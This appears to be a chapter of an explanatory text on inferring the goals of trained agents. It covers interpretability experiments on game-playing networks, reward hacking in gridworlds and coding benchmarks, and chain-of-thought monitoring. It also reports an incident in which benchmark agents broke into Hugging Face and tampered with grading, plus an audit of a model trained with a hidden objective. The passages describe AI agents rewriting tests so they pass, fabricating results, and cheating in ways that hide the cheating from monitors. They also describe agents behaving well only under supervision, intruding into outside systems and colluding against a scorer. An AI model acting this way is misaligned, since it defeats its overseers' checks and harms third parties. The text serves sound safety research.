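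MEG can't distinguish between goals that agree in the situations it covers. On the original CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" would get equally high scores. MEG can also favour a narrower goal than the true one. In a grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four. The best policy's score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When the program could search for any goal that fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, which fits the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

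The result also depends on which variables the tester considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so that score is uninformative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A narrower test is often enough for debugging: the tester checks whether one named goal predicts the agent's choices better than another in the situations where people plan to use the agent. That comparison still depends on the tester's list of goals, but others can repeat it and add their own candidates.

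## Looking for goals inside the network

A tester who watches an agent in new situations can judge the goals on their list only by what the agent does. If the agent is a neural network, the tester can also examine the numbers it computes between receiving an image and choosing an action. If some of those numbers represent a goal, the tester might find that goal before it causes trouble.

### What would count as finding a goal

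Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, called activations. The weights, which training adjusts, determine how one layer's activations affect the next. Networks that process images often arrange their activations in grids called channels. Each position in a channel corresponds roughly to a place in the image, so a tester can display the channel as a map.

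Suppose one channel in the race car's network lights up wherever the finish line is. This might only mean that the network detects the line. There is better evidence that the channel represents a goal if it passes three tests:

- The bright spot follows the finish line when the designers move it away from the end of the tarmac.
- When a tester moves the bright spot without changing the image, the car drives to the new place.
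- Both results hold on tracks that the tester did not use to find the channel.

The second test needs controls, because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network will alter what the agent does. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires the effect of an edit to differ from the effects of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. It also requires edits to leave unrelated information intact. Otherwise, the car might crash after an edit only because the edit damaged its ability to drive.

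### Blinding a CoinRun agent to hazards

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CoinRun for about two billion steps. The network had five convolutional layers, which produce channels, followed by three ordinary layers. It received one 64 × 64 image at a time and had no memory. It output a probability for each of nine actions and a value estimate. The coin gives the only reward, so the value estimate was roughly the estimated chance of completing the level.

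The researchers applied attribution to the third convolutional layer. Attribution divides an output among the activations that contributed to it. If *A* is the list of activations and *F*(*A*) the resulting value, the method multiplies each activation by the average sensitivity of *F* to it as all the activations grow from zero to *A*. The results add up to *F*(*A*) − *F*(0). For example, suppose the value is 0.5 + 0.3*c* − 0.2*b*, where *c* is a coin activation of 1 and *b* is a buzzsaw activation of 2. The coin contributes 0.3 and the buzzsaw −0.4, which together lower the value from 0.5 to 0.4.

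To find out what the activations responded to, Hilton and colleagues first tried a common form of feature visualisation, which adjusts a random image until it strongly activates part of the network. This method produced only clouds of colour. They had more success when they grouped the channels into a few features and collected the patches of real game images that activated each one most. Some features responded mainly to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

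These features helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. It failed about one level in 200. In one failure, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted into it. In another level, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. But the researchers chose these cases by hand and explained them afterwards.

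They made a stronger test by editing the network and predicting which hazards would then kill the agent. If *v* is the direction in the activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, the edit replaces the activations *a* at each position with

*a* − *v*(*v* · *a*)/‖*v*‖².

This removes the buzzsaw component and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers built the operation into the next layer's weights and ran each network on 10,000 levels.

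| Network | Killed by buzzsaw | Killed by enemy moving left | Killed by enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The failures increased where the researchers expected. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the extra deaths from enemies moving right. But the edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The edit had about 39% of this effect, and repeating it raised this to at most about 50% without harming other skills. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

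The edits show that the agent uses these features to avoid hazards, but not whether its goal is to reach the coin. Coins did raise the value estimate, but a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each object, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The value estimate is also a separate output from the choice of action, so a coin could raise it even in an agent that would run past the coin if it were moved.

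### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines an agent that was already known to have a goal problem. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

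Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for path length.

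They then looked inside the network, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. The researchers inspected these channels by eye and found 11 with a bright spot that followed the cheese.

To test these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, a replacement from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such replacements changed the agent's most likely action at the fork 11% of the time, compared with 40% for replacements from mazes with cheese in a different place.

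The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the strength of this edit on one maze, and the same strength worked in others.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to that square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. These figures are per-step probabilities, not rates of reaching the square. With a probability of 0.695 at every step, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target. Real cheese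 attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the researchers had not found everything in the network that responds to cheese.

Another control gave weaker results. Replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% across all squares in 30 mazes when the cheese location was random, and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese's location therefore mattered only for the selected channels, but most of their effect remained when the location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. An average over all squares can also hide large changes at a few forks, where the first test was done.

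In a further experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese and calculated the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference measured how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, adding it should have made the agent more likely to go there. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may have changed where the network detects cheese without changing how the agent responds to it.

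### Decoding and changing plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Earlier researchers had trained a network on it with model-free reinforcement learning. The network had three layers with memory, each with 32 channels, and ran through them three times before every move. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

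Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans with probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict something from a network's activations. One probe took the 32 activations for a square and predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly solve the puzzle itself. Similar probes given the board instead of the activations did much worse.

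The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

They then tried to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. While the agent played, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to one square on the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

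| Edited layer | Agent's route changed | Same, with random directions | Box's route changed | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions changed the agent's route about 30% of the time on average, which shows why a control is necessary. The spread was so wide that at least one of the five random probes for the third layer must have succeeded in over 60% of levels. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent along the other one. Another limitation is that the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, the trained probes did better in every layer. For boxes in the third layer, they succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random probes, and general disruption is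 unlikely to explain that difference.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A network may carry information that has no effect on its actions. For example, a probe might recover the shape of the clouds from the activations of a network driving a race car, even though the car would drive the same way under a clear sky. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but a tester has to change that information inside the network to find out whether the agent uses it.

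Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured both on a similar network. Each edit changed the activations by the smallest amount that would raise a probe's output to a chosen level. They tested about 24,000 cases from standard difficult levels. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and 100 is perfect. The last column counts a case as a success if any of the alternative edits tried on it worked.

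| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |

The box probe reads information that the agent uses. The probe for the next box was also fairly accurate, but editing the information it reads rarely changed what the agent did.

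But a failed edit doesn't prove that the information is unused. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later examined the network's channels one by one and found that the probes had mixed the channels that drive movement with others that were only correlated with it. When they edited the agent-movement channels directly, they changed the action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the rate rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%. They explain that the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. This may be why Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent so reliably, since their levels let it walk to the boxes by either of two routes.

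The 2025 study also tested whether the network needs these channels. It classified 59 of the 96 channels as "path channels", which hold the planned movements of the agent and the boxes. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

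Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, to navigate grids written as text, and used a probe to read the goal's location from its activations. The probe labelled the goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, although it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. But replacing activations in a single layer, at the text positions where the probe had read them, did not change the model's actions. Replacing activations in all layers at once did have an effect at some other positions. The model may use the goal's location in a form that the single-layer edits didn't reach.

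### A target, a plan and a reward

None of these studies found a copy of the training reward. The maze channels hold the location of a possible target, and the Sokoban channels hold a route. A reward function would also have to assign a value to each outcome.

In Sokoban, each step gives a reward of −0.1 and completing the level gives 10, with smaller rewards for single boxes. Without the box rewards or discounting, a 10-step route returns 9 and a 20-step route returns 8. If the path channels held these values, their activations should be weaker for the longer route. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) report that the channels do not encode a route's length.

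The agent usually prefers short routes because of how the network builds them. It extends possible routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. When two routes compete for the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. A shorter route usually connects first, so it usually wins. The researchers exploited this process to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A tester who searched the path channels for a step cost would find none, even though the agent behaves as if steps have a cost.

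Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the path channels to a value function, because they carry positive signals back from targets and negative ones from obstacles. They present the agent as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. The 2024 study, which shares several researchers with this one, did not find a representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing the values of complete plans. Both studies give good evidence that the network has a plan, but whether competition between routes counts as evaluating them depends largely on how evaluation is defined.

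Even a perfectly decoded plan may not show which goal the agent has, because "reach the coin" and "go right" produce the same route on an ordinary CoinRun level.

### Can inspection settle what behaviour leaves open?

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goals, because goals are hard to tell apart from skills and beliefs, and because a system with the wrong goal may behave well during a test if that serves its goal. In an experiment that bears on beliefs, they decoded the language model's map of each grid and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor map and not from a different goal.

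The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Over all moves, the decoded map also explained the model's actions slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%). Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced an uncertain map to a single best guess. The fit improved when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal.

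Inspection also requires the same kind of experiment as a behavioural test. Mini and colleagues could identify the cheese channels only because they moved the cheese. If they had used only training mazes, a channel that marks cheese would have been hard to distinguish from one that marks part of the top-right region. They also knew what to look for, and Bush and colleagues chose in advance the two things their probes would predict. The 2025 Sokoban study could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Even if a tester finds no sign of a harmful goal, the network may have one somewhere they didn't look or in a form they didn't recognise.

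All three games take place on small two-dimensional boards or screens, and the networks' channels preserve that layout, which makes it much easier to match an activation with a cheese square or a box. Varied training may also make features easier to interpret. Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and had two researchers judge what share of the features they could interpret. The ratings ranged from 4% to 53% with 100 levels, and from 70% to 96% with 100,000. The ratings were subjective (the two researchers gave one network 53% and 9%), and Hilton and colleagues call their explanation, that varied training produces interpretable features, highly unproven.

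The 2025 Sokoban study found similar channels and mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starts. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in another type of network and in a version of Pac-Man.

Control over the agents was often temporary. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually made and followed a better one. A tester would expect this if the edit had changed the plan but not whatever produces plans. The researchers suggest another possible reason, that they edited only one square and left contradictory information about the others.

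A tester should therefore check what happens after the first altered action. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which discusses models that infer other agents' goals from their movements, notes that accurate inference does not show that a model represents goals in a separate, editable form. It is better evidence if changing an inferred "desire" changes the model's prediction, but this doesn't show that the rest of the predicted journey would change to match. The paper therefore also compares the new prediction with the goal that a simulated agent chooses when given the same altered desire.

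The 2025 study of the Sokoban network included a demanding test of this kind. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its planned routes faded before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. They had correctly predicted how a change inside the network would affect a whole run in a new situation, but their prediction was about how the agent plans, not what it values.

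## Finding what language-model agents pursue

Researchers had to decode the Sokoban network's plans from its activations. An agent built on a language model, however, produces a transcript that testers can read, although a long run may fill thousands of pages. The transcript contains the agent's instructions, its commands, their results and often a passage of reasoning before each command.

The written objective also takes a different form, often a program that scores the finished work, such as a set of tests for code, or a second language model acting as a grader. The race car could exploit its reward table but not change it, whereas a language-model agent may be able to change the scoring program with the same tools it uses for the task. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and gave them permission to edit the tests. Code that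 compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3. Both models learned to replace the tests with lines that only print a message and so always pass.

### Visible and hidden reward in gridworlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues designed the AI Safety Gridworlds in 2017 as small test worlds for reinforcement learning. Some of them have both an observed reward, which is the written objective, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers intended and which the agent never receives. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these worlds to text so that language models could play them.

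At each step, the model receives the grid as text, writes down its thoughts and moves up, down, left or right. Four models played 100 runs in each world, with at most 50 steps per run and no training on the task. Some of the average scores were:

| World | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
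| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In Tomato Watering, the agent should water plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed score was almost four times its hidden score, which suggests that it used the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed and hidden scores were equal, so it apparently didn't use the bucket. But it didn't water many plants, and its score was only about a third of the highest possible hidden score.

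A gap between the scores shows that the behaviour departs from the designers' intention, but not that the model was pursuing the observed reward. The prompts that Çağatan and Zhao print contain no reward or task description, so an untrained model had to guess its task from the grid.

Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of this ambiguity in Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps of a small track. Adding one sentence that told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to do so raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.4 without any such instruction, and they conclude that an unclear task is not the main cause of the failure. But the added sentence closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so the missing description seems to explain much of the failure.

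### A two-cell loop and a misread tile

The Boat Race track is a ring of eight tiles, and every second tile has an arrow. In the original rules, each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow tile clockwise adds 3. Two clockwise steps round the track give a reward of 3 − 2 = 1. Stepping clockwise onto an arrow tile and then back also gives 1. Over 50 steps, either policy gets an observed reward of about 25. The hidden reward adds 1 for each clockwise step and subtracts 1 for each anticlockwise step, so it is about 50 for circling the track and 0 for stepping back and forth.

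GPT-5-mini fell into this loop, but you can't tell from its average scores. Its hidden reward was higher than its observed reward, so a tester who checked only for observed reward exceeding hidden reward would have missed the loop. Çağatan and Zhao found it by plotting the cell the agent occupied at each step. In the run they show, the agent moves back and forth between the same two cells from step 36 until the end. The plot for Qwen3-235B-Thinking shows it passing through the cells in order, lap after lap.

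In its reasoning at steps 39 and 40, the model describes having gone back and forth, yet it continues. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the model saw no reward, so it may just have been stuck. A tester could remove the arrow from the looping tile and run the model again. If it still moved between the same two cells, the arrow would not be the reason.

The transcripts mattered even more in Safe Interruptibility, where a tile marked "I" may shut the agent down on its way to the goal. A safe agent neither disables nor avoids the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the highest hidden reward of the four models, 41.3, with little variation between batches of runs. Judged by score alone, the model appeared to allow shutdowns.

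The model's reasoning, however, showed that it mistook the "I" for an object to collect and walked straight into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". Its behaviour therefore didn't reflect a preference about interruption, and a model that read the tile correctly might behave quite differently. A tester could relabel the tile or explain what it does, then check whether the safe behaviour remains.

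### What training on the visible reward did

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the observed reward. In this setting the reward does shape the agent, even though the prompt still doesn't mention it. The results for the two largest models were:

| World and model | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
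|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 | about 25 | −56 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 | about 40 | −63 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 | about 22 | −23 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 | about 22 | −29 | about 0 |

(One of the three 7B runs in Absent Supervisor stalled and is not included, and computing costs forced the researchers to stop the 14B runs early.)

Training widened the gap between the two rewards, as Çağatan and Zhao stress, but the hidden reward also rose in every row because the untrained models could hardly play. Training brought the agents closer to the intended behaviour, though they still fell well short of it.

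In Boat Race, models of every size settled on the two-cell loop. Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of four runs from the same starting point and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If all four runs loop, the model never learns what reward a lap would bring. They tried a prompt that encouraged exploration, a longer history of past moves, finer credit for single steps and a bonus for varied output. They tested these changes mainly in other worlds, but the bonus did not break the Boat Race loop either.

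A lack of exploration can't fully explain why the trained models loop in this world. Their loop earned an observed reward of about 22, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking's almost perfect laps earned 24.1, so even a model that had tried a lap would have gained little reward by switching to laps.

The Absent Supervisor environment shows how two scores, the observed reward and the hidden reward, can help a tester infer an agent's policy. A short route to the goal crosses a tile with a penalty of 30. The hidden reward always includes this penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the runs. Suppose the short route earns 42 before any penalty and the long route earns 40.

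| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 27 | 12 |
| Take the short route only when unsupervised | 41 | 26 |
| Always take the long route | 40 | 40 |

GPT-5-mini and the trained 7B model match the first row, and the trained 14B model matches the second. The gap is 15 points in both rows, but the policies are very different. An agent in the first row ignores the supervisor, whereas an agent in the second behaves well only when bad behaviour carries a penalty. If these rough figures are right, the 14B model had learned to tell when bad behaviour carries a penalty. Comparing its routes with and without the supervisor would show whether it had.

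In Island Navigation, training also led the smaller models to walk into the water, which ends the episode. Çağatan and Zhao read the transcripts and found that the models had mistaken the water for the goal, although the behavior looked self-destructive. Training reinforced the mistake because each step subtracts 1 from the score, so an episode that ended quickly in the water scored better than a long, aimless one. In one training run, the 14B model learned to reach the real goal, but in other runs it did not.

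### Exploits in longer tasks

Gridworlds are far simpler than the work people give language-model agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up code. Each agent could run commands and edit files. One program checked whether the results were correct, and another searched the log of commands and file changes for six kinds of exploit, such as editing the scoring code or faking an intermediate result.

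| Model | Correct results | Runs with an exploit | Runs with an exploit, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 started from the same base model. R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning and V3 mostly on examples, but their later training also differed in other ways. Thaman therefore calls the comparison strong evidence of an association, not a clean test of reinforcement learning.

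The overall rates come from about 275 scored tasks and task chains per model, enough to distinguish o3 from GPT-4o but not GPT-4o from DeepSeek-V3. Thaman also reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 in each of the four types of task. With roughly 70 observations per type, a single exploit would be 1.4%, so these rates can't come from simple counts. None of the models is newer than Claude Opus 4.5, and the rates may not hold for later models.

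An exploit doesn't show which objective an agent was pursuing. In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It listed the directory, noticed a file that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two commands instead of about eight. It may have been pursuing the score or a quick finish, or it may have assumed that it could use any file in its workspace. When Thaman removed the file, the same agent did the search properly, which rules out a lack of skill. Telling the agent that the file belongs to the grader would help separate the other explanations.

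Agents seem to exploit more when an honest solution takes more work. The harder tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat as the easier ones, but an honest solution took a median of 23 commands instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Wu and Tang found something similar. When they gave their two models easier programming problems, one kept solving them honestly, although the other still went back to rewriting the tests. Neither result fits an agent that cheats whenever it can. A tester who measures exploits only on easy tasks will probably underestimate how often they occur in use.

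### Searching and grouping transcripts

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts closely. Docent, a tool that the non-profit laboratory Transluce released in 2025, has language models do the first reading. A tester uses it in roughly this order:

1. Load the transcripts and describe a behaviour in ordinary language, for example "the agent changes a test instead of fixing the code".
2. Have a language model read every transcript and mark the passages that match.
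3. Group similar matches into clusters, each with a short description and a count.
4. Open the passages, correct the description and search again.

The tester can also edit a step in a transcript and run the agent again from that point to check whether the step affected what the agent did next. For example, if the agent changed a test just after an error message, the tester can remove the message and see whether the agent still changes the test.

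Unlike the display tools for game-playing agents, this kind of search doesn't require the tester to know which variable or action sequence to look for. But the counts depend on how the tester words the description and how the language model interprets it. A cluster may also group passages that sound alike even though the agents did different things.

A tester can check how reliable a search is by reading a random sample of the transcripts it flagged and another of those it didn't. Thaman did this for the program that detected exploits. Three of 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. The unflagged sample is too small to show that the program missed few exploits. If 5.8% of unflagged runs contained one, a sample of 50 would have a 5% chance of including none. The average exploit rate across the 13 models was 4.6%, so the program could have missed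 as many exploits as it found. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged runs contain an exploit, someone would have to read about 300 of them and find no exploits.

### When to rely on stated reasons

Reasoning text can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied an OpenAI model during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model had found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as ending the program before the tests could run. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught about 95% of such cheating when it could read the reasoning and about 60% when it saw only the actions.

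They then tried to stop the cheating by penalising the model during training whenever GPT-4o found signs of it in the model's reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it.

Even without such pressure, models often leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit faulty rewards on almost every question, but in five of six settings they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

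These results come from a different kind of task than the 95% that GPT-4o caught, so the two need not conflict. A model can follow a hint to answer "C" without writing anything down, but tampering with a test suite takes several steps, which the model may need to work out in text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* by making the bad behaviour hard enough that models had to reason in writing to carry it out. The models then had difficulty hiding it, unless they got substantial help from people or were optimised to avoid detection.

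Thaman's results fall between these extremes. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale. A tester who searched only for rationales would have missed the other 28%.

The rationales Thaman quotes also present the exploit as ordinary efficiency. One model had read the code that checked its work and saw that it needed only a report with plausible numbers to pass. It made up the numbers, submitted an empty model file, and said it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. This explanation is good evidence that the fabrication was deliberate, but much weaker evidence that the time limit caused it. A tester could check whether it did by giving the agent more time.

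The evidence up to late 2026 therefore supports relying on an agent's stated reasons mainly when the task is too hard to do without written reasoning, nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look a certain way, and the agent's actions fit what it wrote. Even then, the absence of a motive from the written reasoning is weak evidence that the agent lacks it. Activations may offer a separate check. Wu and Tang used the network's activations to compute a "shortcut" score, which detects a style of solution rather than a goal. A randomly chosen hacking run scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time.

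### Inferring a purpose after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For each task, an agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have broken in mainly to get information about the scorer, the program that would grade them, rather than to steal the answers.

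Three investigators, two from the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They traced messages to the agents that wrote them and compared those agents' actions with their stated reasons.

The best evidence that the agents did not break in to steal the answers is that they already had them. Within an hour of the board's first message on 8 July, one agent posted a likely method for calculating the flags. Another later extracted a real flag and confirmed that the method worked. The break-in came on 11 July. Many agents had also concluded that their tasks were impossible by the permitted route. If they were right, there was no legitimate solution to steal.

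The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't simply submit the flags they had calculated. They had taken this belief from a published paper about the benchmark, but OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Someone who knew how the scorer worked but not what the agents believed would have found their behaviour baffling. As with the medical AI that switched treatments, an observer has to know an agent's beliefs to infer its goal.

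The agents' earlier work fits the same explanation. In the days before the break-in, most activity on the board was aimed at replacing the target program, altering logs or tampering with the grading so that a flag would look legitimately obtained. Some agents that were about to finish left scripts to report how the scorer behaved. Those agents would have stopped running by the time the reports arrived, so the reports could help only other agents.

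"Understanding the scorer" describes the group's main purpose but doesn't fit every agent equally well, and some of the evidence is less clear. The search for Hugging Face passwords began when one agent noticed a restricted dataset of runs on a similar benchmark, which could have contained solutions as well as clues about scoring. A leading coordinator hoped that the company's servers might host the target programs, so that the agents could swap in easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when others found no such link, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. Many agents also joined partly from a general tendency to help their peers.

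METR hedges its conclusion with "seemed" and says it is less confident in its understanding than it would be for a simpler incident. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the break-in. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, calling the model's analysis "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

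The results here also depended on how the search was worded. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. Agents had faked commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

The agents were more candid in their reasoning text, where they wrote about deceiving the scorer with no apparent attempt to disguise their thoughts. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning, a practice that Baker and colleagues' results support.

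The agents' original messages about calculating flags are available, so the conclusion about the scorer doesn't depend entirely on the AI readers. But the investigators had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't test it in a new situation where seeking answers and seeking information about the scorer would lead to different actions. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted such inquiries to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, which the August investigation did not do.

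### Audits with a known answer

After a real incident, investigators cannot check their conclusion about the agents' purpose against a known answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a case with a known answer by training a model to have a hidden objective. They then asked teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model.

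The planted objective was to do whatever learned reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. The training had three parts:

1. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents that described them as real.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws in its answers.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when someone asked.

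The model then also exploited the five flaws it had only read about. This kind of test can distinguish a model that has learned to please reward models from one that has learned 47 separate habits, because the latter would have no reason to exploit the other five flaws.

Four teams looked for worrying behaviour in a language model and for its cause. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all discovered the model's objective. The fourth team failed to discover it, and could only prompt the model and read its replies.

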